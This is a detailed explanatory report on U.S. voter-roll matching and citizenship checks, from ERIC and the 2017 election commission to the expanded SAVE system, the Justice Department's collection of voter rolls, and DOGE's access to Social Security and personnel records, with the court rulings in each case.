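Seven states started the Electronic Registration Information Center (ERIC) in 2012 as a more careful alternative. Member states govern the nonprofit and send it driver's license records as well as voter lists, so it can compare more fields, including the last four digits of the Social Security number when both records have them.

Two strangers have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of sharing those digits, so requiring the digits to agree would cut the expected number of coincidental matches among New Jersey's Robert Smiths from 3.5 to 0.00035. Agreement adds about 13 points to the linkage score described earlier. License records can also show that someone has a new address. ERIC's members agree to contact most of the people it flags and to invite eligible people who are not registered to sign up. By 2021, 30 states and the District of Columbia belonged,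 but nine Republican-led states left in 2022 and 2023, in part because they objected to the requirement to send those invitations.

ERIC does not let its members share its data with outsiders, so researchers could not easily measure its errors. Huber and colleagues found a way to do so in Wisconsin. In October 2017, ERIC told the state that 341,855 voters might have moved. Wisconsin mailed each of them a postcard, and only 6,153 replied to confirm their address. The state removed the rest from the rolls. After some of them turned up to vote in February 2018, it restored about 12,000 registrations and printed most of the remaining names in separate poll books for later elections that year. Voters listed in these books could sign them and vote if they still lived at their old address.

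Huber and colleagues collected those public poll books from a random sample of precincts, covering 60,145 voters, and looked up each person in the state voter file. They estimate that at least 4% of the suspected movers statewide voted in 2018 from the address that ERIC had flagged as out of date. This is a minimum because it misses people who had not moved and did not vote. Among suspected movers who did vote, about 9% used the flagged address.

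The errors were more common among minority voters. About 2.7% of white voters in the poll books voted at the flagged address, compared with 6.5% of minority voters. The researchers estimated each voter's race because Wisconsin does not record it. They expected apartment buildings and large households to explain the gap, but adjusting for these made almost no difference. They suspect that minority voters move more often, which makes it harder to tell which of several addresses is current. Comparing voters only within the same municipality reduced the gap by about a third.

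More identifying fields would not have prevented many of these errors. State officials found that some voters had registered a car at a business, a vacation home or a child's college address. The license records belonged to the right people but did not show where they lived. Huber and colleagues still think states should use ERIC, because most of the people it flagged had moved and no method avoids every wrong removal. They recommend better notices and an easy way back onto the rolls.

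Sweeney and Visnaw's *Measuring Mistakes* found a lower error rate in Ohio, where between 1% and 1.5% of the 158,857 registration removals announced in 2024 were errors. The two figures measure different procedures, so they do not show that matching has improved.

### The 2017 request for every state's voters

Crosscheck and ERIC both left the files under the control of the states that chose to join. In May 2017 President Trump, who had said that millions of illegal votes cost him the popular vote, created a federal commission on election integrity. Vice President Mike Pence chaired it, and Kobach was vice chair. On June 28, Kobach asked every state for its publicly available voter data, including, where the law allowed, names, addresses, birth dates, party, voting history since 2006, felony convictions, military status and the last four digits of Social Security numbers.

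The data that states could lawfully release would have been badly suited to finding double voters. Many states publish only part of a voter's birth date. Good Authority's *Pence's voter fraud commission will almost certainly find thousands of duplicate registrations* calculates that a randomly chosen voter has a 13.6% chance of sharing a full name, birth month and birth year with another voter. The chance is 36.2% if only the full name and birth year are compared. The Social Security digits would have removed nearly all these false matches, but most states keep them confidential. If the commission had obtained those digits, it would have held an accurate national list of voters that included many people's party and how often they voted.

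By CNN's count in early July, 44 states had refused to provide at least some of what Kobach wanted, though many were willing to send publicly available records. Officials cited state privacy laws, the danger of putting the records in one place, and doubts about the commission's purpose. Officials from both parties refused. Mississippi's Republican secretary of state, Delbert Hosemann, said the commission could "go jump in the Gulf of Mexico". Even Kansas, Kobach's own state, could not lawfully hand over the Social Security digits.

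Privacy groups sued, and the commission stopped collecting data for two weeks until a judge declined to block the collection. Trump dissolved the commission on January 3, 2018, blaming the states' refusals and the cost of the lawsuits. The government told a court it would destroy the voter data it had received rather than give the data to Homeland Security. In 2025 the Justice Department began asking states for their voter files again.

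## The expanded SAVE system and the federal collection of voter rolls, 2025 to 2026

On March 25, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14248, which directed federal agencies to help states find ineligible voters. The order required the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to give election officials free access to systems for checking citizenship, and the Social Security Administration to make its databases available for the same purpose. It also required DHS and the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the administration's cost-cutting team, to compare voter records with immigration databases. DHS soon rebuilt SAVE, an immigration database, so that states could run their whole voter rolls through it. Meanwhile, the Justice Department demanded complete copies of the rolls from nearly every state.

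### What changed in SAVE

SAVE stands for Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements. In 1986 Congress required such a system so that agencies could check whether immigrants qualified for public benefits. States began signing agreements in 2005 to check voters with SAVE, but they seldom used it for that purpose. Friedman and Orey (2026) explain why in *Evaluating How the USCIS SAVE System Performs in Practice*. DHS charged state and local offices for each search, accepted only one person at a time, and required an immigration number, which election offices rarely have. SAVE also returned nothing on citizens born in the United States. Florida, Texas and three other states sued the federal government because the system could not answer most of their requests.

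In May 2025 DHS linked SAVE to the Numident, Social Security's master file, which covers most Americans, but the agencies did not merge their files. Officials can now search by full Social Security number or its last four digits, and can upload thousands of voter records at once for free. By October 2026, 101 election offices in 29 states had signed up to use SAVE to check voters. NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) points out that a state that uploads its list also gives its voters' information to the federal government.

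### How a search works

The Department of Justice's *Application to Stay the Order of the United States District Court* (2026), a request to the Supreme Court with the lower courts' rulings attached, describes the procedure.

1. A state official fills in a spreadsheet with each voter's name, birth date, full or partial Social Security number, and the reason for the search. The official can add an immigration number.
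2. SAVE sends the list to Social Security's system, which reports whether the details match a record, whether the person has died, and which citizenship code the record carries. "A" means a US citizen. Most of the other codes describe types of noncitizen, such as "B" for an immigrant who may work. Some records have no code.
3. If the record does not show a living citizen, SAVE looks for an immigration number in the state's upload or in the Social Security record. If it finds one, it searches 16 more federal systems.
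4. If those systems do not confirm citizenship either, a DHS analyst searches further, in paper files if necessary.
5. SAVE returns an answer, such as "U.S. Citizen", "Lawful Permanent Resident" or a request for more information. Unless the answer is "citizen", the state's agreement with DHS tells it to ask the voter for proof.

If SAVE finds no immigration number in step 3, the search stops. The state must then either contact the voter or supply the number itself, which it probably cannot do.

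The government says that SAVE "never definitively asserts that a person is not a U.S. citizen". That is a fair description of a request for more information, but it is hard to reconcile with a response of "Lawful Permanent Resident", since permanent residents are by definition not citizens.

### One voter's record

Anthony Nel was born in South Africa and became a US citizen as a teenager, more than a decade ago. In 2025 Texas ran its list of more than 18 million voters through SAVE, and in October it announced that the list included 2,724 "potential noncitizens", one of whom was Nel. Michigan Public's *Trump's SAVE tool is looking for noncitizen voters* (2025) reports that he received a notice giving him 30 days to send a passport, birth certificate or naturalization certificate. If he missed the deadline, he would lose his registration, but he could have it reinstated immediately by showing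 the document later. Officials canceled his registration that December, according to a legal complaint quoted in WIRED's *DHS’s Data Grab Is Getting Citizens Kicked Off Voter Rolls*.

Nel had applied for a Social Security number before he became a citizen, and his file still listed him as a noncitizen. The law does not require people to tell Social Security when they naturalize, so the agency usually finds out only when they request a replacement card or claim a benefit. A search for Nel could therefore match his name, birth date and number to the right record and still wrongly identify him as a noncitizen.

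The later steps are meant to correct such errors, but they can do so only if SAVE has the person's immigration number and another agency's records show the naturalization. The U.S. Commission on Civil Rights warned in 2018, in a passage quoted by the Brennan Center, that SAVE did not cover all naturalized citizens or everyone born abroad to American parents.

Still, the later steps probably correct most of the outdated records. If SAVE had relied on the Numident alone, it would probably have flagged far more people than it did, because the Numident did not show the citizenship of millions of people in the 2020 population count described earlier.

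DHS warned in internal privacy reviews from July and September 2025 that "shortfalls in data accuracy" in Social Security's citizenship data could produce false results. Social Security had said in an earlier letter that its data were not reliable for checking citizenship, according to Fair Elections Center's *Voting Rights Project*.

### What states did with the flags

Before confirming SAVE's results, Missouri officials told counties to make flagged voters temporarily unable to vote, according to the Texas Tribune, which also reports that SAVE was wrong in hundreds of cases. Brianna Lennon, the clerk of Boone County, received a list of 74 names. The second was that of a man whom one of her employees had helped register at his naturalization ceremony. More than half of the people on the list turned out to be citizens. DHS later had to correct the results it had sent to five states, according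 to Campaign Legal Center's *What Is the SAVE System?*.

Texas told its counties to investigate, and they mailed notices like Nel's. When some voters proved their citizenship, a state spokesperson said this showed that the process was "working exactly as it should". That is true for people who receive the letter and have the right papers at hand. But Votebeat (2026) found that before the state compared the flagged names with its own driver's license records, some counties had already removed voters who had not replied. Those records confirmed that some of the 2,724 were citizens, and the state told counties to reinstate them immediately, according to The Fulcrum. Texas could have made that comparison before the counties mailed any notices. In 1988, after Massachusetts made a similar mistake with its welfare rolls, Congress required agencies to verify benefit matches independently.

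Some states give voters a month to prove their eligibility, while others suspend their registration immediately, according to the Associated Press article *Critics fear a midterm purge as the Trump administration promotes program* (2026).

### What the error figures measure

On December 7, 2026, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, published the first systematic study of the expanded SAVE. *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) and *1 in 5 ‘potential noncitizens’ flagged by DHS database are citizens* (Stella, 2026) describe its findings. *Supreme Court lets Trump administration use revamped federal voter eligibility database* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Travis County, Texas, had reviewed its own flagged voters. The Washington Times (2026) obtained an accuracy score that DHS had given Congress. The figures from the study,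 the county, and DHS are easy to confuse because each is a percentage of something different.

| Figure | What it is a percentage of | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04% flagged | Voters checked in 26 states: 28,635 flagged and more than 65 million confirmed as citizens | Department of Justice |
| 0.018% flagged | The millions of voters covered by the Bipartisan Policy Center's study | Stella |
| 22% citizens | Flagged voters in the study, which had detailed data from four jurisdictions | Stella |
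| At least 10%, probably up to 21%, citizens | The 97 voters flagged in Travis County | PBS News |
| 98% correct | Manual checks by DHS employees in 2025 | The Washington Times |

The 22% applies only to flagged voters. Nissenbaum writes at one point that SAVE misidentified "at least one in five American voters", which overstates the error several thousandfold. Multiplying 22% by 0.018%, the share of checked voters who were flagged, gives about one wrongly flagged citizen for every 25,000 voters checked. However, the errors mainly affect naturalized citizens. If they made up a tenth of the voters checked and accounted for all the errors, SAVE would wrongly flag about one in 2,500 of them.

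At the same 22% rate, about 6,300 of the 28,635 people the government flagged would be citizens. The four jurisdictions may not be typical, and according to the study, the true share is "likely higher" than 22%. One reason to expect a higher share is that officials can't distinguish a citizen who never answers the letter from a noncitizen. The Travis County range has a similar gap between confirmed and probable citizens.

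The DHS accuracy score fell from 99% in 2024 to 98% in 2025, and the department lowered its target from 99% to 97%. The Washington Times infers that the system is flagging thousands of citizens. The score cannot support that estimate, because it covers only the cases that employees checked by hand, and an employee's mistake could be either wrongly flagging a citizen or wrongly clearing a noncitizen.

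No one has measured how many noncitizens SAVE wrongly confirms as citizens, which would require checking a sample of the 65 million against better records. There is also no national count of eligible voters who lost their registration because of a flag. The 28,635 figure is not a count of noncitizens, much less of illegal votes.

SAVE has nevertheless found some noncitizens. *What One State Found When Probing Voter Rolls for Noncitizens* (Lucas, 2026) reports that Alabama identified 186 on its rolls, about two dozen of whom had voted. Alabama's secretary of state, Wes Allen, said this disproved claims that noncitizen voting was not a problem. Louisiana checked nearly all of its 2.9 million voters and found 79 "likely noncitizens" who had voted at least once since the 1980s, according to PolitiFact. Utah's audit of more than 2 million voter records in April 2026 found 27 noncitizens and 25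 probable ones. These results support Allen's claim that noncitizens sometimes register and vote, but they also show that the numbers are tiny, even in states that checked almost every voter.

The Bipartisan Policy Center concluded that SAVE performs poorly as the only check of citizenship but is valuable as a first screen. The evidence supports this. With SAVE, officials need to ask few voters for citizenship documents, and the list of remaining voters is short enough that they can check each name against other records before writing to anyone.

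### The fight over SAVE in court

The League of Women Voters and the Electronic Privacy Information Center sued in September 2025. They argued that the overhaul disclosed people's Social Security records without consent and that outdated records would cause citizens to lose their registrations. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan refused to suspend the system that November because the plaintiffs had not shown irreparable harm. Texas and other states continued to use it, and the League returned to court with members, including Nel, whose registrations officials had canceled.

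On June 22, 2026, Sooknanan ruled for the plaintiffs and set the overhaul aside. She held that it violated the Privacy Act's disclosure limits and public notice requirement, as well as a confidentiality rule in the Social Security Act. DHS had launched the expanded SAVE in May 2025 but did not publish a notice describing it until October 31, and that notice took effect before the public could comment. The department's own privacy reviews had described the system as "not in compliance" with the Privacy Act. Sooknanan wrote that Congress had passed the Act to prevent this kind of centralized data bank.

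The government relied mainly on a 1996 immigration law that requires DHS to answer when a state asks about someone's citizenship, and bars other laws from restricting the exchange of information about citizenship or immigration status. The government argued that DHS needs Social Security records to comply because states often lack immigration numbers. It also said that states, not SAVE, decide whether to cancel a registration, and that DHS tells them only whether a person is a citizen and whether they have died.

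The 1996 law is the government's best argument, because its wording is broad and the old SAVE could not answer most questions about voters. But the link between Social Security and DHS carries more than citizenship status. When a state supplies only the last four digits of a voter's Social Security number, Social Security sends DHS the full number, and the law's wording applies less clearly to that transfer. The argument about who cancels registrations is also weaker in practice, since Missouri and some Texas counties acted on a flag without other evidence that the person was not a citizen.

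DHS turned off the new features, but Florida, Indiana, Iowa and Ohio had settled their suit over the old SAVE in return for the ability to search by Social Security number and in bulk. On July 7 a federal court in Florida ordered DHS to honor the settlement, so DHS restored some features for those four states and kept them off for everyone else.

On September 4, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one not to pause Sooknanan's ruling. The majority faulted DHS for not properly making its argument (Martinez, 2026, *Federal Appeals Court Declines to Revive DHS's Overhauled Voter Database*). The confidentiality rule covers records that an agency obtains under laws passed since October 1990. The government argued that Social Security collected its records under older laws, but the majority held that this argument came too late and would have failed anyway. The dissenting judge,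 Gregory Katsas, accepted the argument and would have excused the delay. He also thought the rest of Sooknanan's reasoning was unlikely to survive an appeal.

On September 25, the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to temporarily restore the expanded SAVE, CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026) reports. Federal law bars states from systematically removing voters within 90 days of a federal election but allows decisions about individuals. The majority reasoned that Sooknanan's order kept the government from helping with those decisions. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan, objected that the majority had not considered the harm to recently naturalized citizens, who might lose their registrations or have to prove their citizenship before voting.

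The order did not settle whether the overhaul is legal. It lasts until the appeal ends and the justices have dealt with any request to hear the case, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Department of Homeland Security, et al., Applicants v. League of Women Voters* (2026). Richer (2026), in *Supreme Court Reauthorizes SAVE Program, but It’s Not as Big a Deal*, expected little effect on how elections run and perhaps a small improvement in the voter rolls. He was probably right about November, because the 90-day limit was already in force. Later elections could be different, because states will have time to act on bulk searches.

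### The Justice Department's demand for the rolls

SAVE is voluntary, and states that use it need to send DHS only a few identifying details. But starting in spring 2025, the Justice Department asked 49 states and the District of Columbia for their complete, unredacted voter rolls, including names, birth dates, addresses, and driver's license and Social Security numbers. In many states, these files also show each voter's party registration and which elections they voted in, information that a citizenship check does not require.

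Department lawyers said they needed the rolls to make sure states followed federal voting laws and to find noncitizens. The request had some logic, since an outsider cannot easily judge the accuracy of a state's list without seeing it, and Social Security numbers reduce false matches. But officials were reluctant to say exactly how they would use the data, even when judges pressed them, according to Knutson (2026) in *Trump is building a national voter registry, threatening state control of elections*. The article was written for Democracy Docket, a site founded by the Democratic election lawyer Marc Elias.

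At least 18 states handed over their files. The department sued 30 others and the District of Columbia. By mid-October 2026 it had lost in 26 federal district courts and in the Sixth Circuit, the first appeals court to rule against it.

Rivas (2026), in *Federal judge shuts down Trump DOJ's nationwide voter roll crusade*, also in Democracy Docket, reports that the Justice Department gave the voter files it obtained to DHS, which ran them through SAVE. States in the program agreed to remove, within 45 days, any voters the department identified as ineligible and then send in an updated list. The department also arranged to share the files, which states had collected to run elections, with Homeland Security Investigations, an arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, for possible criminal cases.

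On October 9, in a case brought by the advocacy group Common Cause and individual voters, Sooknanan struck down the whole policy. She held that none of the three voting laws the department cited authorized it, and that officials had not adequately considered the risk of misidentifying citizens. To satisfy the Privacy Act, the department had tried to fit the rolls into an existing system of records on the "subjects" of voter-fraud investigations. Sooknanan called this "nonsensical" because people who register to vote do not expect to become subjects of a federal investigation.

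The ruling also barred the Justice Department from using the 18 states' files in the program. The department may not collect every state's voter rolls and check them itself, but states can still run their own lists through SAVE. The ruling therefore did not conflict with the Supreme Court's order two weeks earlier.

### Lists of citizens

Trump signed a second elections order on March 31, 2026. It directs federal agencies to compile a list of eligible voters for each state and calls on the Postal Service to deliver mail ballots only to people on approved lists, according to New Jersey Globe's *Supreme Court lets Trump advance mail-ballot restrictions over Jackson’s dissent*. A coalition of 23 states and the District of Columbia sued.

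A lower court blocked the order, but the Supreme Court lifted that block on August 24. The justices thought the challenge was premature because DHS and the Postal Service had not issued final rules, according to Campaign Legal Center's *SCOTUS Order Granting Stay of States' Injunction* (2026). They did not decide whether the order was lawful. Another federal judge had ruled in a separate case on August 11, according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump voting executive order to move forward pending challenges* (2026). PBS News reported that the attempt to restrict mail ballots had failed by late September, but the administration was still compiling the lists of citizens. The Supreme Court's order on SAVE allowed it to use the expanded system to compile them.

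Missing records matter more for such a list than for a SAVE search. When SAVE cannot confirm a registered voter's citizenship, the state is supposed to write to that person. But a citizen missing from a list of approved voters might not find out until their ballot failed to arrive. Knutson warns that the administration may use the lists to replace the states' own rolls. That remains a prediction, though the March order shows that officials intended to use the lists to decide who received a mail ballot.

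### The "Unlawful Voter Initiative"

In August 2026, while Sooknanan's ruling against SAVE was still in force, DHS began its own search for noncitizen voters. Most of what the public knows about the search comes from an anonymous whistleblower in the department. Senator Padilla's office (2026) published letters that summarize the whistleblower's statement of September 8.

The whistleblower alleges that on August 21 managers told fraud investigators at the immigration service to drop their other work and watch a training video on an "Unlawful Voter Initiative". Four days later they started reviewing names. Their quota was allegedly 40 people a day, which allows about 12 minutes for each. DHS supplied a California voter file that, according to the training materials, contained "supplemental magic" and included "a lot of U.S. citizens". The whistleblower also claims that officers had to accept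 the registration and voting dates in this file as correct, even if they had reason to doubt them, and create law enforcement records on people who appeared to have voted unlawfully.

Officers allegedly looked up voting records by entering people's personal details on state websites meant only for the voters themselves. Senators Alex Padilla and Adam Schiff asked California's attorney general to consider whether this broke state law. They also asked how DHS had obtained the California file, since the state had refused to give its rolls to the Justice Department.

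The government has confirmed part of the account, but the quota, the flawed file and the impersonation of voters remain allegations. Knutson (2026), in *DOJ partially confirms DHS whistleblower allegations in new notice to federal court*, reports that the Justice Department told Sooknanan on September 14 that DHS had "reactivated" its link to Social Security's databases and used the data to help determine whether people had voted illegally. The Justice Department argued that these searches were not part of SAVE and so did not violate her order. DHS says it conducted the investigation "diligently and professionally".

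If these claims are true, the initiative had fewer safeguards than SAVE. A voter flagged by SAVE is supposed to get a letter and a chance to respond. But a person may never learn that an officer has created a law enforcement record about them, and other officials could rely on that record later.

Neither SAVE nor the initiative appears to have used AI. The Justice Department describes SAVE as a series of database searches followed by manual review, and the whistleblower describes officers looking people up one at a time. "Supplemental magic" could refer to almost any kind of added data. A quota of 12 minutes per person would give officials a reason to automate the reviews, but it does not show that they did.

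### After the November election

Five weeks before the midterms, News From The States' *Trump thwarted in hunt for rare noncitizen voters as midterms near* (2026) reported that the searches had led to no purges big enough to meaningfully affect the results. According to Stella, the administration also tried to get states to throw out thousands of ballots, largely without success.

The Supreme Court's order on SAVE was still in force in late November. The justices are also due to decide whether the 90-day limit protects people a state believes are noncitizens. Two appeals courts have said that it does, and one has said that it does not. If the limit does not apply, a state could run its whole voter roll through SAVE weeks before an election, leaving a wrongly flagged citizen little time to find a certificate and respond.

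In a second report in December, the Bipartisan Policy Center proposed that Congress replace SAVE as the main citizenship check. States would instead use the Social Security check they have run on new voters since the 2000s. The Center argues that clear legislation would make this check less vulnerable to changes of administration, and that the check might be more accurate than SAVE. It would need substantial changes, since it does not report citizenship and still fails to match many requests. It would also rely on the same Social Security records that were out of date for Nel, and these could be out of date for others unless DHS told the Social Security Administration each time someone naturalized.

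## DOGE's access to Social Security and personnel records

DOGE staff searched the Numident directly before Homeland Security linked SAVE to it in May 2025. DOGE began placing people in federal agencies in January 2025. Within weeks they could open Social Security's records on nearly everyone in the country, and the Office of Personnel Management's (OPM) records on tens of millions of current and former federal employees and job applicants. Most of the firm evidence about what they did comes from the lawsuits that followed.

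### The order on information silos

Trump created DOGE on January 20, 2025, to modernize government technology. Two months later he signed *Executive Order 14243* (2025) on "information silos," which directs agency heads to give designated officials "full and prompt access" to all unclassified records, including by consolidating them within and between agencies. Its stated aim is to reduce duplication and detect overpayments and fraud.

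The order also calls for "unfettered access" to data from every state program that receives federal money, including data stored by private companies. It gives the Labor Department the same access to unemployment records. Its definition of an agency excludes the Executive Office of the President, so it does not open that office's records.

Elon Musk, who led DOGE, argued that the biggest vulnerability for fraud was that government databases "don't talk to each other" (Rogelberg, 2026, *Judge*). Project Match and later programs did find improper payments by comparing lists, but they compared particular files for a stated purpose, which does not require giving a small team access to everything. The watchdog group POGO objected that the order ignored good data security practice and served deportation more than efficiency.

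The order applies only "to the maximum extent consistent with law", so it did not override the Privacy Act. Agencies could more easily change their own rules, and the order gave agency heads 30 days to rescind or modify guidance that hindered data sharing and to recommend changes to their regulations and Privacy Act notices. *H.R. 6749* (Houchin, 2025), a bill to write the order into law, went to a House committee that December.

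### What DOGE staff could see

In January and February 2025, one DOGE employee at the Treasury could view, copy and print data in three of the systems that pay tax refunds, benefits and federal salaries, according to GAO's *Treasury Needs to Fully Implement Data Protection Controls* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Worker Got Treasury Payment Data Without Security Checks* adds that officials mistakenly gave the employee power to change and delete data in one system, though GAO found no sign that anyone altered it. The employee also sent unencrypted payment information to a DOGE team at another agency without approval.

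DOGE staff at the Labor Department and the Department of Health and Human Services gained access to systems holding medical files, financial histories and Social Security numbers, according to the court's opinion in *AFL-CIO v. Department of Labor*. In March 2026, Judge John Bates declined to rule for either side in the case. Bloomberg Law's *DOGE Data Access Lawsuit Shifts to Fight Over Employment Status* reports that the parties still disagreed about whether the DOGE staff were employees of those agencies. Their status matters because the Privacy Act's need-to-know exception covers only an agency's own staff.

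### Evidence of a central database

The court records in these cases describe access to many separate systems but do not establish that DOGE combined them into one database. The closest thing to a combined database in those records is the expanded SAVE, which searches several agencies' systems but leaves the files where they are.

Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026), an NPR investigation, reports that DOGE funneled data from several agencies into immigration enforcement. Critics quoted by Rogelberg warned that a centralized database would attract hackers and give the government unprecedented power. However, a person with accounts at two agencies can compare the agencies' records without such a database.

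Aram Moghaddassi, a DOGE engineer, worked at Homeland Security and Social Security simultaneously. In March 2025 he gained access to SAVE, telling Social Security officials that he needed it to detect fraud and improper payments. NPR found that later that week he asked an aide to Florida's governor for the state's voter data.

### The Social Security case

Social Security's rules had allowed employees to see only the records they needed, with names removed where possible. The DOGE team, about ten people, asked for much broader access. In the appeals court opinion *American Federation of State, County and Municipal Employees v. Social Security Administration*, Heytens (2026) writes that career officials resigned during a standoff over the request and a new acting head granted it. The records included bank details, tax information and medical histories.

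Two unions and a retirees' group sued on February 21, 2025. The government said the team needed the records to find fraud and modernize the agency's technology. Judge Ellen Hollander was not persuaded and compared the access to "hitting a fly with a sledgehammer". On March 20, the day Trump signed the information-silos order, she issued a temporary restraining order that cut off the team's access to personal data.

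Hollander replaced it with a preliminary injunction on April 17. DOGE staff with proper training and vetting could still use anonymized records, and could see specific records that identified people if they showed a need. They had to delete personal data they already held. These limits would not have stopped a fraud investigation, though the agency's evidence suggested that one might take longer without full access.

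On June 6 the Supreme Court suspended the injunction. Its short order listed the usual legal factors without explaining how they applied, and allowed the team to have the records "in order for those members to do their work". Hollander's two orders had been in force for 78 days, based on the dates in AFSCME's *Motion for Discovery* (2026).

### A copy of the Numident in the cloud

In late August 2025 Charles Borges, Social Security's chief data officer, told Congress and the Office of Special Counsel that DOGE staff had copied the Numident, a file covering more than 450 million Social Security numbers, to a cloud server. The Office investigates misconduct by federal employees. Borges said the copying came after the Supreme Court's order and that the server lacked independent security controls. Government Executive's *DOGE officials face Hatch Act referrals* (2026) reports that, by his account,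 the missing controls included independent tracking of who had access to the data.

Borges resigned days later. He did not claim to have seen a leak, and he could not check for one because he was locked out of the server. In September a government lawyer told the appeals court that there was no evidence anyone had compromised the data. Frank Bisignano, the agency's commissioner, told lawmakers that Social Security had not leaked the Numident or shared it without authorization. In these statements, neither disputed that DOGE had made the copy.

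### The January 2026 corrections

On January 16, 2026, the Justice Department told Hollander that several of the government's earlier statements to her had been wrong or incomplete. The law professor Steve Vladeck counted six material misstatements. Swift (2026), in *AFSCME v. SSA*, a letter from a lawyer for the plaintiffs, attaches the full notice. It discloses these events, all from 2025:

- On March 3 a DOGE team member emailed Homeland Security an encrypted file, copying a senior DOGE adviser and a DOGE employee at the Labor Department. Social Security believes the file held the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, but it cannot open it. It does not know whether the two people copied had the password.
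- From March 7 to March 17 team members shared data through Cloudflare, an outside service that the agency had not approved for storing its data. The agency cannot tell what they shared or whether the data are still there.
- On the morning of March 24, four days after the restraining order, a team member searched the Numident for personal information. The team's access ended around noon.
- The agency twice granted new access to personal data after the restraining order. A team member never used the first grant. The second lasted from April 9 to June 11, and the agency does not know whether anyone used it to view personal data.

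The use of Cloudflare is separate from the cloud copy that Borges described. The notice does not mention that copy, but it supports another of his claims, that DOGE staff kept some access after the restraining order.

### The Voter Data Agreement

The notice also says that in March 2025 a political advocacy group asked two members of the DOGE team to analyze state voter rolls the group had acquired. The group said it wanted to prove voter fraud and "overturn election results in certain States". One of them signed a "Voter Data Agreement" as a Social Security employee and sent it to the group on March 24.

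The agreement never went through the agency's procedures for exchanging data. The agency learned of it only in November 2025, during a review unrelated to the lawsuit, and found no evidence that anyone at the agency outside the DOGE team had known of it. In December it referred the matter to the Office of Special Counsel as two possible violations of the Hatch Act, which restricts federal employees' political activity.

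A footnote in the notice says that emails suggest the group could have asked DOGE team members to match Social Security data to the voter rolls. The agency had "not yet seen evidence" that anyone shared its data with the group. Some accounts did not distinguish between a possible request and actual sharing. Government Executive quotes Kathleen Romig of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research organization, as saying that DOGE staff had shared sensitive data with the group, but the notice does not say that.

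Because the group already had the voter rolls, a DOGE employee could also have compared them with Social Security's records inside the agency, without sending the group any data. The notice does not say whether anyone did this. The 1988 matching law probably would not have required a review board to approve the comparison, because it would not have involved benefits or federal payrolls.

DOGE ran some comparison of this kind that spring, according to Antonio Gracias, an investor on the Social Security team. He said publicly that it had found thousands of noncitizens registered to vote in a handful of states. By the end of April, he had told reporters that DOGE had referred for prosecution 57 people who "may or may not have voted". No evidence connects his search to the advocacy group.

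The government has not named the group. True the Vote, an organization that has made unsupported claims of election fraud, publicly appealed to DOGE in early March 2025 to audit the voter rolls. The legal group Democracy Forward says True the Vote is "widely suspected" to be the other party, according to FedScoop's *Lawsuit seeks release of SSA records on DOGE’s voter data agreement* (2026). The timing is consistent with that suspicion but does not prove that True the Vote made the agreement. Democracy Forward, which represents the plaintiffs in the Social Security case, has sued for a copy of the agreement.

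### What later inquiries found

In February 2026, in response to questions from the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee, Bisignano (2026) said the agency had searched its electronic records, manually reviewed a year of emails from its "special government employees", and made forensic copies of the hardware the people involved had used. It again found no evidence that data went to the group. This finding is stronger than the January statement because the agency had by then looked specifically for a transfer. But the agency was investigating itself, and it had already admitted that it could not see what staff put on Cloudflare.

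Bisignano also wrote that the signer was the agency's acting chief information officer, who left in June 2025. Bisignano did not say in the letter whether the man already held that post when he signed. Either way, a man who had bypassed Social Security's data-sharing rules was in charge of its computer systems, and the agency apparently did not know what he had done.

A second whistleblower complained to the agency's inspector general in January 2026. According to press accounts, the complaint alleges that a former DOGE engineer told coworkers he had copies of the Numident and another Social Security database, at least one of them on a thumb drive, and planned to share them with his new employer, a government contractor. Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson wrote in April that the allegation had "not yet been substantiated".

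The appeals court ruled that month, and nine of its 15 judges agreed that people suffer a real injury when an agency opens their records to someone with no right to see them. The government had argued that it could not matter which employees saw the records. Heytens compared such access to a psychiatrist giving a patient's private journal to the office janitor.

A different set of nine judges nevertheless threw out the injunction. Heytens and two others found no irreparable harm on the original record, because the plaintiffs might later win damages or an order to destroy the data. The other six would have followed the Supreme Court's order. All nine declined to weigh the January corrections, which Hollander had not seen when she issued the injunction, though Heytens called them "alarming". Judge Robert King, writing for the six dissenters, said the corrections showed the DOGE staff to be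 "rogue actors" whose activities were hidden from the agency.

Heytens's reasoning is hard to reconcile with how damages and deletion orders work. Under the Supreme Court's reading of the Privacy Act, a person whose only loss is privacy usually cannot collect damages. Ordering DOGE staff to delete the data works only if someone knows where every copy is.

Days later Hollander let the plaintiffs start gathering evidence about DOGE's conduct. The government asked her to reverse that decision, arguing in the Social Security Administration's *Defendants' Motion to Rescind or Stay Court's April 14 Order* (2026) that the case was moot because the whole DOGE team had left. It also argued that the plaintiffs had sued over access to the data, not misuse of it. She refused on June 26.

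FedScoop's *Senators push Bisignano on DOGE’s SSA moves after ‘inadequate responses’* (2026) reports that two Democratic senators said in July that the Social Security Administration had refused to give them unredacted information about the voter-data complaint. None of these inquiries has publicly shown that Social Security data reached the group, or that anyone used it to challenge an election.

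### The ruling on personnel records

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps employment records, background checks, medical files and bank details on federal workers, retirees and job applicants. In 2015, hackers exposed the personal information of 22.1 million people in its systems, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

Starting in January 2025, OPM gave about 20 DOGE staff broad access to these systems. Current and former federal workers and their unions sued on February 11, according to *Opinion and Order* (Cote, 2025). Judge Denise Cote issued a preliminary injunction in their favor that June, and on October 20, 2026, she ruled that OPM had broken the law.

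According to *Victory! Court Rules OPM Data Disclosure to DOGE Is Unlawful* (Trujillo, 2026), written by an EFF lawyer for the workers, OPM violated the Privacy Act's limits on disclosing records and its requirement that agencies keep them secure. The government said that DOGE needed the data to modernize OPM. But earlier modernization projects had not required personal information, and Cote found no evidence that modernization was what led OPM to open its files so widely and quickly. She wrote that the government's lawyers "barely defend" the legality of the access.

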